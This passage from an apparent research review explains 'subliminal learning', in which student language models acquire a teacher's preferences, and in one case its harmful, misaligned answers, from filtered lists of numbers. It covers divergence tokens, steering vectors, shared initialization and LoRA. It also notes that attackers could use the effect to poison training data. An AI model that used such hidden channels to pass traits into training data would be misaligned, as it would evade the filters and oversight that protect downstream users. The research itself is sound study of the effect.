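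The original abstract, quoted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025), reports the same effect with computer code and with reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer. Code leaves more room for ordinary hints, such as a variable called "owl". Cloud and colleagues therefore removed every code sample that contained the animal's name and had a language model look for subtler references, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

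In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, here meaning that it gave harmful answers. The student gave harmful answers too, although Cloud and colleagues had removed all numbers with negative associations. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found a similar effect with a teacher that had a malicious system prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers, 29.55% of the student's responses were misaligned. Penalizing movement toward the trait during training reduced this to 6.45%.

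*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the animal result in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with slightly larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes. Results for Llama-3.1-8B conflict. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) saw very little change in their students, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's students named the target animal almost every time. The amount of data may be part of the reason, since Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 lists per animal and Hu and colleagues used 10,000.

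Tang and colleagues tested whether a student just says the teacher's animal, such as "dog", more often everywhere. They used Pythia, a family of small open models. On sentences about a favorite animal, the probability of the teacher's animal rose by 0.29 to 0.47. On unrelated sentences, such as "The capital of France is", it rose by 0.018 on average. The combined probability of nine other animals fell slightly on the favorite-animal sentences, so the student had acquired a fairly specific preference.

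### Searching the numbers for a message

If the lists contain a hidden message, some rule should connect the numbers with the animal. Hadley and Gultepe give the example that a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. They call this a semantic link, one the model learned from the content of its training text, while a non-semantic link would be an accident of the weights.

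Cloud and colleagues had language models examine the lists of numbers and also put hundreds or thousands of examples into a model's context, but neither method identified the trait. Such tests could miss a weak semantic link, so Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights before making both teacher and student from it. If the transfer relied on associations like the nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This favors accidental links, but Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the experiment and acknowledge that it doesn't prove that noise drives the effect in unaltered models.

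Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that some number tokens are "entangled" with animal tokens, so that raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". But Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that students still acquired the trait without any entangled tokens in their training data.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) gave some teachers a prompt about loving cats and others a prompt about hating them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. If the data carried a message about loving cats, the two groups of students should have differed more. For cats, the topic transferred but mostly not the attitude. The teacher's attitude mattered more for other traits. Students named crimson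 as their favorite color in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%.

### Where differently biased teachers diverge

Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect to divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different favorites would write different tokens. Suppose that after "192, 483" a teacher with an owl prompt would most likely write 86, while teachers with cat or dog prompts would write 218. The next token then carries information about the prompt. Such positions are rare, and at all others the teachers have the same most likely next token.

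Researchers test a token's role by masking it, which means the student still receives the token as input but its prediction is left out of the loss. Amjith and colleagues report that masking the divergence tokens removed most of the transfer. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a milder test, which masked only the first token in each example at which the teacher departed from the original model, less than 6% of the tokens. This masking reduced the measured effect by 45% with 10,000 examples, but by only 16% with 60,000. The rest of each example must therefore carry information too, and more examples seem to make up for the masked tokens.

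No single number has to be very informative. Take a teacher that gives probability 0.5 to "7", 0.3 to "4" and 0.2 to "9", and suppose that without its owl prompt the probabilities would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Liu, Dong and colleagues define the "preference gap" of a piece of text as

gap = ln(probability with the prompt) − ln(probability without the prompt)

The gap is 0.223 for "7", −0.288 for "4" and 0 for "9". A single "4" is therefore evidence against the owl prompt. But the teacher writes "7" 50% of the time and "4" only 30% of the time, so the average gap is 0.5 × 0.223 − 0.3 × 0.288, or about 0.025. Liu, Dong and colleagues prove that this average is positive whenever the prompt changes the probabilities. The average equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

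A small average bias can add up over a long training run. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that the gap of a single example hardly predicted how far one training step on it would move the student toward the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's movement was between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging within groups raises correlations almost automatically because it removes noise, but it also reflects how training works, since a student learns from thousands of examples together.

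### A direction inside the student

Blank and colleagues use steering vectors to explain why a student that learns to predict biased numbers starts naming owls. A steering vector is a direction that, when added to a model's activations, shifts its behavior toward a trait. To get the teacher's vector, they ran the model on the same requests with a trait prompt and with a neutral one, then took the average difference in activations. To get the student's vector, they ran it with a neutral prompt before and after fine-tuning and took the average change in activations.

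During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. In a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. Blank and colleagues then tested whether each vector was sufficient and whether it was necessary.

| Vector | Test | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
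| Student's | Sufficiency | Add it to the original model | The model expresses the trait much more often |
| Student's | Necessity | Undo the student's change along this direction | Over half of the effect disappears |
| Teacher's | Sufficiency | Add it to the model that writes the lists, with no trait prompt | Students acquire the trait from the lists |
| Teacher's | Necessity | Remove it while the teacher writes the lists, keeping the prompt | Students acquire almost none of the trait |

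The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more an animal's vector changed the original model's answers, the more the preference for that animal tended to transfer (a correlation of 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's answers, and students didn't acquire preferences for those animals from the numbers.

Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, which correspond to no concept. Students learned these vectors too, but acquired no recognizable trait. The numbers transmit a shift in the activations, which becomes a preference for cats only if the model already has a direction with that effect. The random-vector result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the numbers carry a message about an animal.

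The explanation is incomplete. In Qwen, the student's vector reproduces only part of the effect, and undoing the vector removes only part of it. The results were also less clear after ten epochs of training than after two. Tang and colleagues compared 102 Pythia teachers that all preferred dogs and found that the strength of a teacher's own preference predicted transfer well. After they accounted for that strength, the steering effect added almost nothing to the prediction.

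Hadley and Gultepe disagree more directly. In their experiments, students of steered teachers reproduced the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not. This comparison isn't quite a test of Blank and colleagues' claim, because Hadley and Gultepe derived their cat vector from requests for information about cats, not from a prompt about loving them. Their stronger evidence is that the trait didn't reliably transfer when they trained a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers. However, they tried only one layer in each model, and another might have worked.

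The results of Amjith and colleagues, who used a version of Qwen that also processes images, fit better with Blank and colleagues' account. Training on numbers alone shifted the model's representations of unrelated images toward the teacher's favorite. Adding one constant vector to the original model shifted them in the same direction, about twice as far. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that the steering and entanglement accounts describe the same mechanism, because a single shift inside the network raises the probabilities of several related tokens.

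### Recovering the teacher's prompt

Hu and colleagues have come closest to extracting a message from the numbers. They start from the fact that, on average, a teacher's own system prompt predicts its lists best. Any other prompt has a higher expected loss, by the same kind of average gap as in the example with "7" and "4". So in principle, one can recover the prompt by searching for the text that makes the lists most predictable.

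The SALVE method first finds 128 input vectors that make the lists easier to predict but don't correspond to any words. It puts these vectors where the system prompt would normally be and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. It then builds an answer sentence by sentence, keeping the candidates that predict the lists best. In 18 of 20 runs with Qwen, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One prompt recovered from cat lists described an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

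The lists therefore contain enough information to identify the prompt, at least for someone who has the model. In a search without access to the model's internal workings, GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts over many rounds. It saw examples from the lists and the scores of its earlier proposals, but never named the animal.

Another search method found strings of gibberish that, used as prompts, helped the model predict the lists almost as well as SALVE's prompts did. The average loss was 0.52 with no prompt, 0.45 with the gibberish, 0.44 with SALVE's prompts and 0.41 with the true prompt. But the gibberish hardly changed the model's favorite animal. So a prompt can produce most of the improvement in prediction without mentioning the animal.

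SALVE also worked on lists that had hardly changed the student, including those from Llama models. The same lists did produce the preference when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the weights that encode the input tokens. So the data can contain a trace of the prompt even when the student doesn't acquire the trait.

Such a trace is more like handwriting than a message. An expert may be able to tell who wrote a shopping list even though none of the items are about the writer.

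### How much the number frequencies explain

Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its replies, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order and their connection to the requests. This sharply reduced the transfer of the trait in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma. Both groups concluded that the effect depends on the structure of the sequences and not on particular numbers.

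Tang and colleagues got a different result in Pythia. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them write lists of numbers, and counted how often each number came first. They then built new lists by drawing each number independently according to these frequencies. Across three versions of Pythia and four animals, the new lists retained 40–92% of the transfer. For example, the probability that a student would name a dog was 0.73 after training on the teacher's own lists, 0.46 after training on the new ones and 0.01 in the control, so the new lists retained 62% of the increase. In four OLMo models, which are larger, they retained only 5–36% of the transfer of a preference for elephants.

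It matters which numbers are common. Tang and colleagues swapped the frequencies among numbers of the same length, so that some numbers were still much more common than others, but not the same ones. The transfer nearly disappeared in five of six comparisons.

The high figures for Pythia need a qualification because the teachers' own lists in the dog experiment averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers, so there was hardly any order to lose. Fine-tuning had taught these teachers to stop early. The new lists had about ten numbers each, which gave the student more draws from the same frequencies. When Tang and colleagues cut the new lists to one number, only 29% of the transfer remained. With twelve other teachers that wrote longer lists, the new lists retained an average of 11% of the transfer. Frequencies can carry a preference on their own, but these results don't show that they carry most of it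 when lists are of normal length.

Anyone who counts how often each number appears in a dataset can see a signal in those frequencies, but nothing in the counts would make a person think of dogs.

The carrier is more obvious in distillation on full probabilities. Even if the text never mentions a bear, the teacher can give the word "bear" a raised probability at many points, and the student learns to match it. In one such experiment, Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each point and left out 43 tokens for animal names. This greatly reduced the transfer of a preference for bears, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

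### Random numbers and no teacher

In all these experiments, the numbers or their frequencies came from a biased model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, instead used a random-number generator that made every number from 0 to 999 equally likely. Training on all of these numbers left the model's favorite animal roughly the same, but masking some of them changed it dramatically.

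Long and Paulo took 19,990 requests to continue a list and filled the replies with random numbers. They trained a first student on everything. Then, for every number in every reply, they estimated whether training on it would push that student toward answering "elephant" when asked for its favorite animal. The estimate compares two gradients, one for answering "elephant" and one for predicting the number. A small gradient step on the number changes the loss on "elephant" by approximately

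−learning rate × (gradient for "elephant" · gradient for the number)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient for "elephant" is (2, −1). If a 713 in some reply has the gradient (0.5, 0.2), the products add up to 0.8, so training on it lowers the loss on "elephant" and makes that answer more probable. If a 64 has the gradient (−0.3, 0.4), the sum is −1, and training on it makes "elephant" less probable. The actual scores also subtract the average for 16 other animals, because otherwise they might mostly reflect a push toward naming animals in general.

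Finally, Long and Paulo trained new students from the original model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same lists, masking either the most anti-elephant or the most pro-elephant numbers. The original model named the elephant as its favorite in 17% of answers. The table gives averages over five students per setting.

| Share of numbers masked | Elephant answers, anti-elephant numbers masked | Elephant answers, pro-elephant numbers masked |
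|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 27% | 80% | about 0% |
| 50% | 92% | about 0% |
| 90% | 83% | about 0% |

Masking random numbers left the figure between 18% and 21%. With 27% of the numbers masked, the figure also rose for other animals, from 2% to 54% for cats, 4% to 45% for wolves and 13% to 47% for lions. Some animals that the model rarely named, such as snakes and dragons, reached only 6–8%, and the figure for polar bears barely changed.

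Many numbers contributed to the effect, not just a few. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers from most pro-elephant to most anti-elephant and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time. As the masked tenth moved from the pro-elephant end to the anti-elephant end, the share of elephant answers rose steadily from 1% to 50%, so even moderately scored numbers had some influence.

The information behind the preference for elephants enters through the choice of which numbers to mask, because the scores are based on questions with "elephant" as the answer. If most replies had ten numbers, masking 27% of the numbers meant choosing about 54,000 of them. The mask resembles a teacher's prompt in that both give some numbers more weight in training than they would otherwise have.

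Crossing out numbers, as Long and Paulo did, differs from writing a hidden message, because the remaining numbers spell nothing. If someone crosses out letters in a long random string until the rest spells "elephant", anyone who can read will find the word. Here, only the gradients of a particular model connect the remaining numbers with elephants, and the numbers that work best differ between models, even between models made by the same recipe with different random seeds or a different order of training data. The lists themselves can't contain a message about elephants in particular, because the same lists also produced students that favored cats or wolves.

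This is the clearest evidence that data can instill a preference that no model had beforehand. It doesn't prove that the owl experiment works the same way. Long and Paulo call their work preliminary and don't know why the method works. The method works best in models that treat a multi-digit number as a single token. The scores also depend on the stage of training. When they calculated the scores from the original model instead of the first student, masking the anti-elephant numbers raised elephant answers to only 25–28%.

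Filtering with scores of this kind is a less dependable way to remove a trait than Long and Paulo's results might suggest. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it is not reliable. In some Llama and OLMo models, tokens scored as working against the trait actually strengthened it.

### The student as a perceiver

The numbers affect the student, so one part of the psychologists' definition clearly fits. The effect is also larger than most found in people, and it lasts because fine-tuning changes the weights.

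The idea of a threshold fits subliminal learning badly. People miss a flashed word because it is too brief, but the student network receives every number in full, and its whole task is to predict these numbers. Even a masked token remains part of the student's input, whereas a psychologist's mask keeps people from seeing the word. Someone who sees a flashed word for longer will read it, but looking at the list of numbers for longer will not reveal an owl.

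Language Log makes essentially this objection, calling the term "somewhat misleading" because psychologists use it for stimuli that people can normally interpret. SALVE gets from the numbers to the word "cats" by working out which prompt would make the lists most predictable. This doesn't provide the better conditions, because it infers where the numbers came from rather than making a faint stimulus stronger.

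In Long and Paulo's experiment, the elephant and cat students received exactly the same numbers as input, and only the numbers that counted toward the loss differed. Researchers explain different effects in the human experiments by different stimuli. The students had the same stimulus, so it can't explain why they ended up with different favorites.

The definition also assumes a perceiver with conscious experiences. None of these experiments tests whether a language model has any, and the explanations in terms of gradients and activations don't require them.

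The best argument for the word "subliminal" is that the effect occurs without recognition. Models that read the lists cannot identify the trait, yet training on the lists instills it. Similarly, a person can fail a forced-choice test on a hidden word but still respond to it. The resemblance is loose, however, because a single exposure produces both the failure and the response in a person, while reading and training are different processes in a language model. Training changes the model's weights, which reading does not, and it doesn't require the model to identify anything.

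The experiments of Watanabe and colleagues with moving dots are a closer parallel than those with flashed words. Their participants also learned from a weak statistical regularity over many exposures. But they learned to see the direction the dots had shown, while the numbers have no feature that resembles an owl.

In the owl experiment, people who inspect the data see ordinary numbers, and a filter that searches for references to owls finds none. If there is a threshold for detection, it applies to these people and filters, but the student model is what acquires the preference. In psychology, by contrast, the person who misses the stimulus is also the one it affects.

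The popular sense of "subliminal" fits somewhat better because it depends less on a threshold, but it implies that somebody hid the influence on purpose. Cloud and colleagues chose the teacher's prompt deliberately, but nobody selected numbers to convey it, and the teacher's only task was to continue the lists. Hadley and Gultepe warn that attackers could use the effect to poison training data, in which case they would be hiding the influence on purpose.

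## Whether teacher and student must share an initialization

If the link between the numbers and the owls is an accident of one model's weights, only a student with the same weights should be able to learn it. The early evidence fit this well, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem in which a shared initialization guarantees that the student doesn't move away from its teacher. The theorem doesn't establish that a shared initialization is necessary, though several later papers treat it as a requirement. Experiments from 2026 have found transfer without it.

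### Failed transfers between language models

Blank and colleagues gave a Qwen model with seven billion weights (7B) a prompt about loving cats, had it write lists of numbers, then trained several other models on the lists. They also trained a Qwen student on lists from an OLMo teacher.

| Teacher | Student | Cat answers before training | Cat answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
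| Qwen 7B | Qwen 0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 7B | OLMo 7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Only the copy of the teacher learned to favor cats. Results between the two families were similar for dogs and tigers. The largest rise was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%, while tigers became less popular whichever family the teacher came from.

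This fits Hadley and Gultepe's proposal that the links between the numbers and cats are accidental. They treat the teacher as close to a random network when it writes numbers, so on their account only a student with the same arbitrary connections can link those numbers to cats. Their explanation is plausible, but Blank and colleagues used one training recipe for these tests, and transfer could still occur under another.

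### A digit classifier that learns from noise

Cloud and colleagues devised a much smaller experiment that isolates the role of the starting weights, and other groups have repeated it. The network takes in a picture of a handwritten digit and has one output for each of the ten digits, plus a few auxiliary outputs that have no task. Researchers train the teacher to recognize digits using only the ten digit outputs. They then train the student to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, so the student never trains on a picture of a digit or on a label.

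*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that such a student still recognized 75% of real digits when it started from the same random weights as its teacher. When it started from different weights, it recognized 9.5%, about what guessing would give.

The auxiliary outputs carry information about digits because they use the same hidden layers as the digit outputs, and those layers change when the teacher learns digits. Li and colleagues checked this by freezing parts of the student. It reached 73% accuracy when only the shared layers could change, but 8% when only the weights of the auxiliary outputs could. Noise also worked better than real pictures of digits, which they attribute to noise exercising more of the network.

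The size of the effect varies a lot. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with three auxiliary outputs and 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students averaged 55%, ranging from 26% to 76%.

### Why a shared start helps

The core of the theorem is short if the student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by d, a list with one small change per weight. Let J be the table of rates at which each output on the student's training data changes with each weight. Multiplying a small change in the weights by J gives the resulting change in the outputs, so the teacher's outputs move by Jd.

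The student is still at the start, so Jd is also the gap that it has to close. The gradient of its loss is −JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. One gradient step therefore moves the student by

student's step = learning rate × JᵀJd

To see whether this step agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the matching entries of the two and add the products, as in Long and Paulo's scores for random numbers:

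d · student's step = learning rate × (Jd · Jd) = learning rate × |Jd|²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the direction in which the teacher moved, whatever the training data are. The product is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student trains on. Noise or lists of numbers can therefore work as training data without resembling the trait, as long as they produce outputs that the teacher's change affects.

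To conclude that the student moves toward the trait, we must also assume that the teacher learned it in a single gradient step on some loss. Then d points in the direction of steepest descent on that loss, so a small student step with a positive inner product with d also lowers it.

A model with two weights shows where the shared start matters. Its output on the training data is the first weight times the second, and the strength of its trait is the first weight. The teacher starts at (1, 1) and strengthens its trait by moving to (1.2, 1), so d is (0.2, 0) and its output on the data rises from 1 to 1.2. Three students train toward 1.2 with a learning rate of 0.1. All three start with the same output on the data, 1.

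| Student's start | Student's step | d · step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), same as the teacher | (0.02, 0.02) | 0.004 |
| (2, 0.5) | (0.01, 0.04) | 0.002 |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.02, −0.02) | −0.004 |

For the first student, Jd is 0.2, so the formula gives the same 0.004 (0.1 × 0.2²). The student at (−1, −1) gets closer to the target by the same amount, but because its second weight is negative, it does so by lowering its first weight, which moves its trait away from the teacher's. The student at (2, 0.5) also starts at a different point from the teacher, but its trait moves toward the teacher's, so transfer is still possible without a shared start, though it is no longer guaranteed.

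Li and colleagues call a shared initialization a strict prerequisite. Their derivation follows the student's digit outputs instead of its weights and arrives at the same kind of squared term. It shows that a shared initialization is enough under certain simplifying assumptions. Their claim that it is also necessary depends on their experiment with different starting weights.

### What the theorem leaves open

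The theorem fixes the sign of the product but not its size. If the teacher in the example had moved to (1.2, 0.8), the effects of its two changes on the output would have canceled to a first approximation, and the product would have been zero. Something similar may happen in language models. Tang and colleagues made teachers and students from the same partly trained versions of Pythia. Teachers made from early versions had a nearly perfect preference for the chosen animal, but their students acquired little of it. Transfer through numbers became strong only late in pretraining, although teacher and student always had the same starting point.

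The derivation also covers only one small step. After that, the student has left the common start, and the table J changes as the student moves. To check later steps, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient on the noise at each step with the gradient that would improve its digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of the steps, but only slightly, with an average similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a network of this size, with about 270,000 weights, typically have a similarity of about 0.002, positive or negative.

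The student seems to learn from this slight agreement. Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part of each gradient whenever it helped with digits, and accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. They left the shared part in when it hurt, which biases the test somewhat against the trait, but a fall to chance is still strong evidence. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpful part accumulates over many steps while drift and interference from other examples average out, but they assume this averaging and don't prove it.

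Another gap is that the derivation gives the student the teacher's complete outputs, not sampled tokens. The result carries over to the cross-entropy loss if the student sees all the teacher's probabilities. Schrodi and colleagues point out in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that transfer is expected in that case but is more puzzling through sampled tokens. In the earlier example, the teacher gives "7", "4" and "9" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, training on the full probabilities pushes its three scores by 0.1, −0.1 and 0. If the student instead trains on a single sampled "4", the pushes are −0.4, 0.6 and −0.2, which are larger and mostly in the wrong direction. Over many draws, the pushes average out to 0.1, −0.1 and 0 again, so with sampled text the guarantee holds only on average.

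The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the owl experiment, the system prompt changed no weights, so d is zero. But if a prompt acts like a constant vector added to the activations, as the steering-vector account proposes, we can treat that vector as a change in an extra set of weights and make the same argument with the vector as d. Blank and colleagues found that gradients on a prompted teacher's numbers have a small but consistent component along its vector. This account doesn't explain the digit experiment, though. When they let the student in that experiment change only the constants it adds to its activations, its accuracy stayed close to chance.

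### Transfer without a shared start

Even in the digit experiment, the student may not need to share the teacher's initialization. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Learning Through Noise* that closely matched starting weights are unnecessary and that transfer depends on compatible output heads, the final layers that turn hidden activations into outputs. This helps explain the freezing experiment by Li and colleagues. A student whose digit head never changes can recognize digits only if its hidden layers learn to represent them in a form that the head already maps to the correct outputs.

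The theorem requires the student to begin fine-tuning from exactly the same weights as the teacher, which for language models means in practice that both start from the same pretrained model. Two language models can also share a start in a weaker sense, if they have the same random weights before pretraining but then grow apart as they train on different text, or on the same text in a different order.

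Tang and colleagues tested these possibilities separately. Their Pythia models, with 160 million parameters each, differed in their random starting weights, in the order of their training text, or in both. Their OLMo models, with a billion parameters each, differed in starting weights, in the collection of training text, or in both. The published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights had exactly the same weights as the original model at step 1, so Tang and colleagues trained two new models.

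For each pair of models, Tang and colleagues made about ten teachers and trained students on each teacher's numbers under at least 30 different settings. An average over all settings could hide an effect that occurs in only some, so they counted "exceedances", which are students that give the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student for the same pair of models does. The controls trained on numbers from a model without the teacher's preference. If the highest probability from any control is 3%, a student at 2.9% doesn't count, even if the control with the same settings is at only 1%.

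Some students will beat every control by luck, because there are about ten students for each control. To estimate how many, Tang and colleagues randomly chose one run in each group to label as the control, counted again, and repeated this 20,000 times. The "chance limit" in the table is the count that 95% of these shuffles did not exceed. The gain, which the table gives only for the exceedances, is the student's probability minus that of the control with the same settings, in percentage points.

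| Teacher and student | Share of runs that are exceedances | Exceedances | Chance limit | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 5,806 | 258 | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same initialization, different data order | 47% | 5,730 | 383 | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initialization, same data order | 16% | 957 | 264 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 5,010 | 586 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
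| OLMo: same model | 86% | 907 | 62 | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same initialization, different text | 37% | 785 | 101 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different initialization, same text | 48% | 501 | 61 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 767 | 101 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1,703 | 401 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 774 | 229 | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every count is far above the chance limit. Preferences can pass through numbers between models that share neither their random starting weights nor the order of their training text, and even between models with different designs. Most of these gains are small, however, and in both families the gains are much larger between copies of the same model.

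The Pythia medians of 6.0 and 0.8 exaggerate the benefit of a shared initialization, because the two groups of runs mix the four animals in different proportions. Dogs, which transferred most easily, account for 55% of the runs with a shared initialization but only 25% of the runs where both properties differ. For dogs alone the medians are 10.4 and 5.6, so the ratio is about two instead of more than seven. For pigs both medians are 0.4.

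Across all the dog runs, not just the exceedances, the average gain was still higher with a shared initialization, by 6.8 points, than when both the initialization and the order of the text differed. Sharing only the order of the text gave no such benefit.

In OLMo, Tang and colleagues detected no benefit from a shared initialization. The average gain was 0.3 points lower with it than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the OLMo and Pythia tests weren't quite the same. Pythia models with a shared initialization were trained on the same text in a different order, while the corresponding OLMo models were trained on different text, which may have erased more of what they had in common at the start.

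Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the original starting weights and data order, but on different hardware. Small rounding differences can accumulate over such a long run. Transfer between the original and the copy was only about as strong as between models trained on the text in a different order. Starting fine-tuning from the same trained weights helps transfer most, and sharing only the random weights from before pretraining helps much less.

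Transfer between two models can fail because the teacher is weak at transmitting or the student is weak at acquiring, as well as because the models differ. Tang and colleagues made teachers from 13 stages of a model's pretraining, then trained students from each stage on each teacher's numbers. In Pythia, they could predict most of the results by multiplying a score for the teacher's stage by a score for the student's stage, with a correction for how close the two stages were. Some stages made good teachers but poor students. If transfer fails in a test that runs in only one direction, the test can't distinguish a weak teacher or a weak student from a mismatch between the models.

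The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that made the students worse at modeling ordinary text. The training did hardly any such damage in OLMo, so damage can't explain the effect in general, but the largest Pythia gains may be unusual in practice.

### Full probabilities and ordinary prose

Transfer between different models is easier when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. Among the Pythia-160M versions, teachers made from the student's own base model had no consistent advantage. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher from a different model passed on more of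 the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

This is weaker evidence than it seems for the kind of transfer seen in the owl experiment, because the teacher's probabilities include its probability for the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing transferred from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Most of the transfer between those two models had therefore come from the probabilities of animal names, which any model could learn from.

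Ordinary prose can contain such hints too. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. Hu and colleagues add that this seems possible when the requests to the teacher cover a broad range of meanings. For example, a teacher with a preference for tigers might mention stripes or jungles a little more often. A filter that removes the word "tiger" would miss these mentions, and a student from any family could learn from them.

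Meaning seems to matter much less between copies of the same model. Li and colleagues gave three kinds of requests to a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. Its students named cats in 91% of answers when the requests involved random numbers, 63% when they were gibberish and 34% when they were medical questions. Less meaningful requests therefore worked better between copies, while the clearest successes between families involved meaningful text. Perhaps traits can pass both through quirks that only copies share and through associations that many models learn.

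The transfer through numbers between Pythia and OLMo is harder to explain. Numbers carry little meaning, but both models learned from large collections of human text and may have picked up some of the same links between numbers and words, such as between "nine" and "cat" from the saying that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe's argument allows for this, since it requires similar initializations only if the relevant connections don't arise naturally from training on similar data. Nobody has shown that these connections explain the result.

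### Low-rank training and the optimizer

Some researchers have argued that a shared start isn't enough in language models and that transfer also depends on how the student trains. Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each table of weights:

new weights = old weights + (α / r) × B × A

B and A are narrow tables, and α is a constant the researcher picks. The rank, r, is the width of B and the height of A. For a square table with 3,584 rows, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 12.8 million weights, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 57,344.

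In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best rank for Qwen was 8 for cats but 64 for eagles and owls, and dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Transfer also depended on the system prompts used in training and testing. In one case, students trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 13% without one. The figure was 9% before training. Testing with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore easily miss the effect.

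Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient steps instead of Adam. They think a few of the adapter's weights have gradients so large that they dominate plain gradient steps, and that Adam's rescaling prevents this. To support this explanation, they froze the tenth of the adapter's weights that Adam gives the smallest steps and used the same scale for all the others. Plain gradient steps then produced transfer.

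Tang and colleagues tried the same combinations in Pythia-160M and got different results for plain steps.

| Weights trained | Update rule | Blank and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | Adam | transfer | transfer |
| LoRA only | plain gradient steps | no transfer | transfer |
| All | Adam | no transfer | no transfer |
| All | plain gradient steps | no transfer | weaker transfer |

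Tang and colleagues attribute their success with plain steps to the learning rate, which had to be several hundred times higher than for Adam. This may not be the whole explanation, because Blank and colleagues also raised the learning rate until plain steps fitted the numbers about as well as Adam did, and still saw no transfer. Another group reported success with plain steps, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce it with that group's settings.

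Blank and colleagues also used much larger models, mostly with prompted teachers and two passes through the data, while Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers, trained students for 20 passes, and tested only dogs and lions. Tang and colleagues' successful students also got noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The results show that neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary in every model, but both may be needed in practice for models like Qwen.

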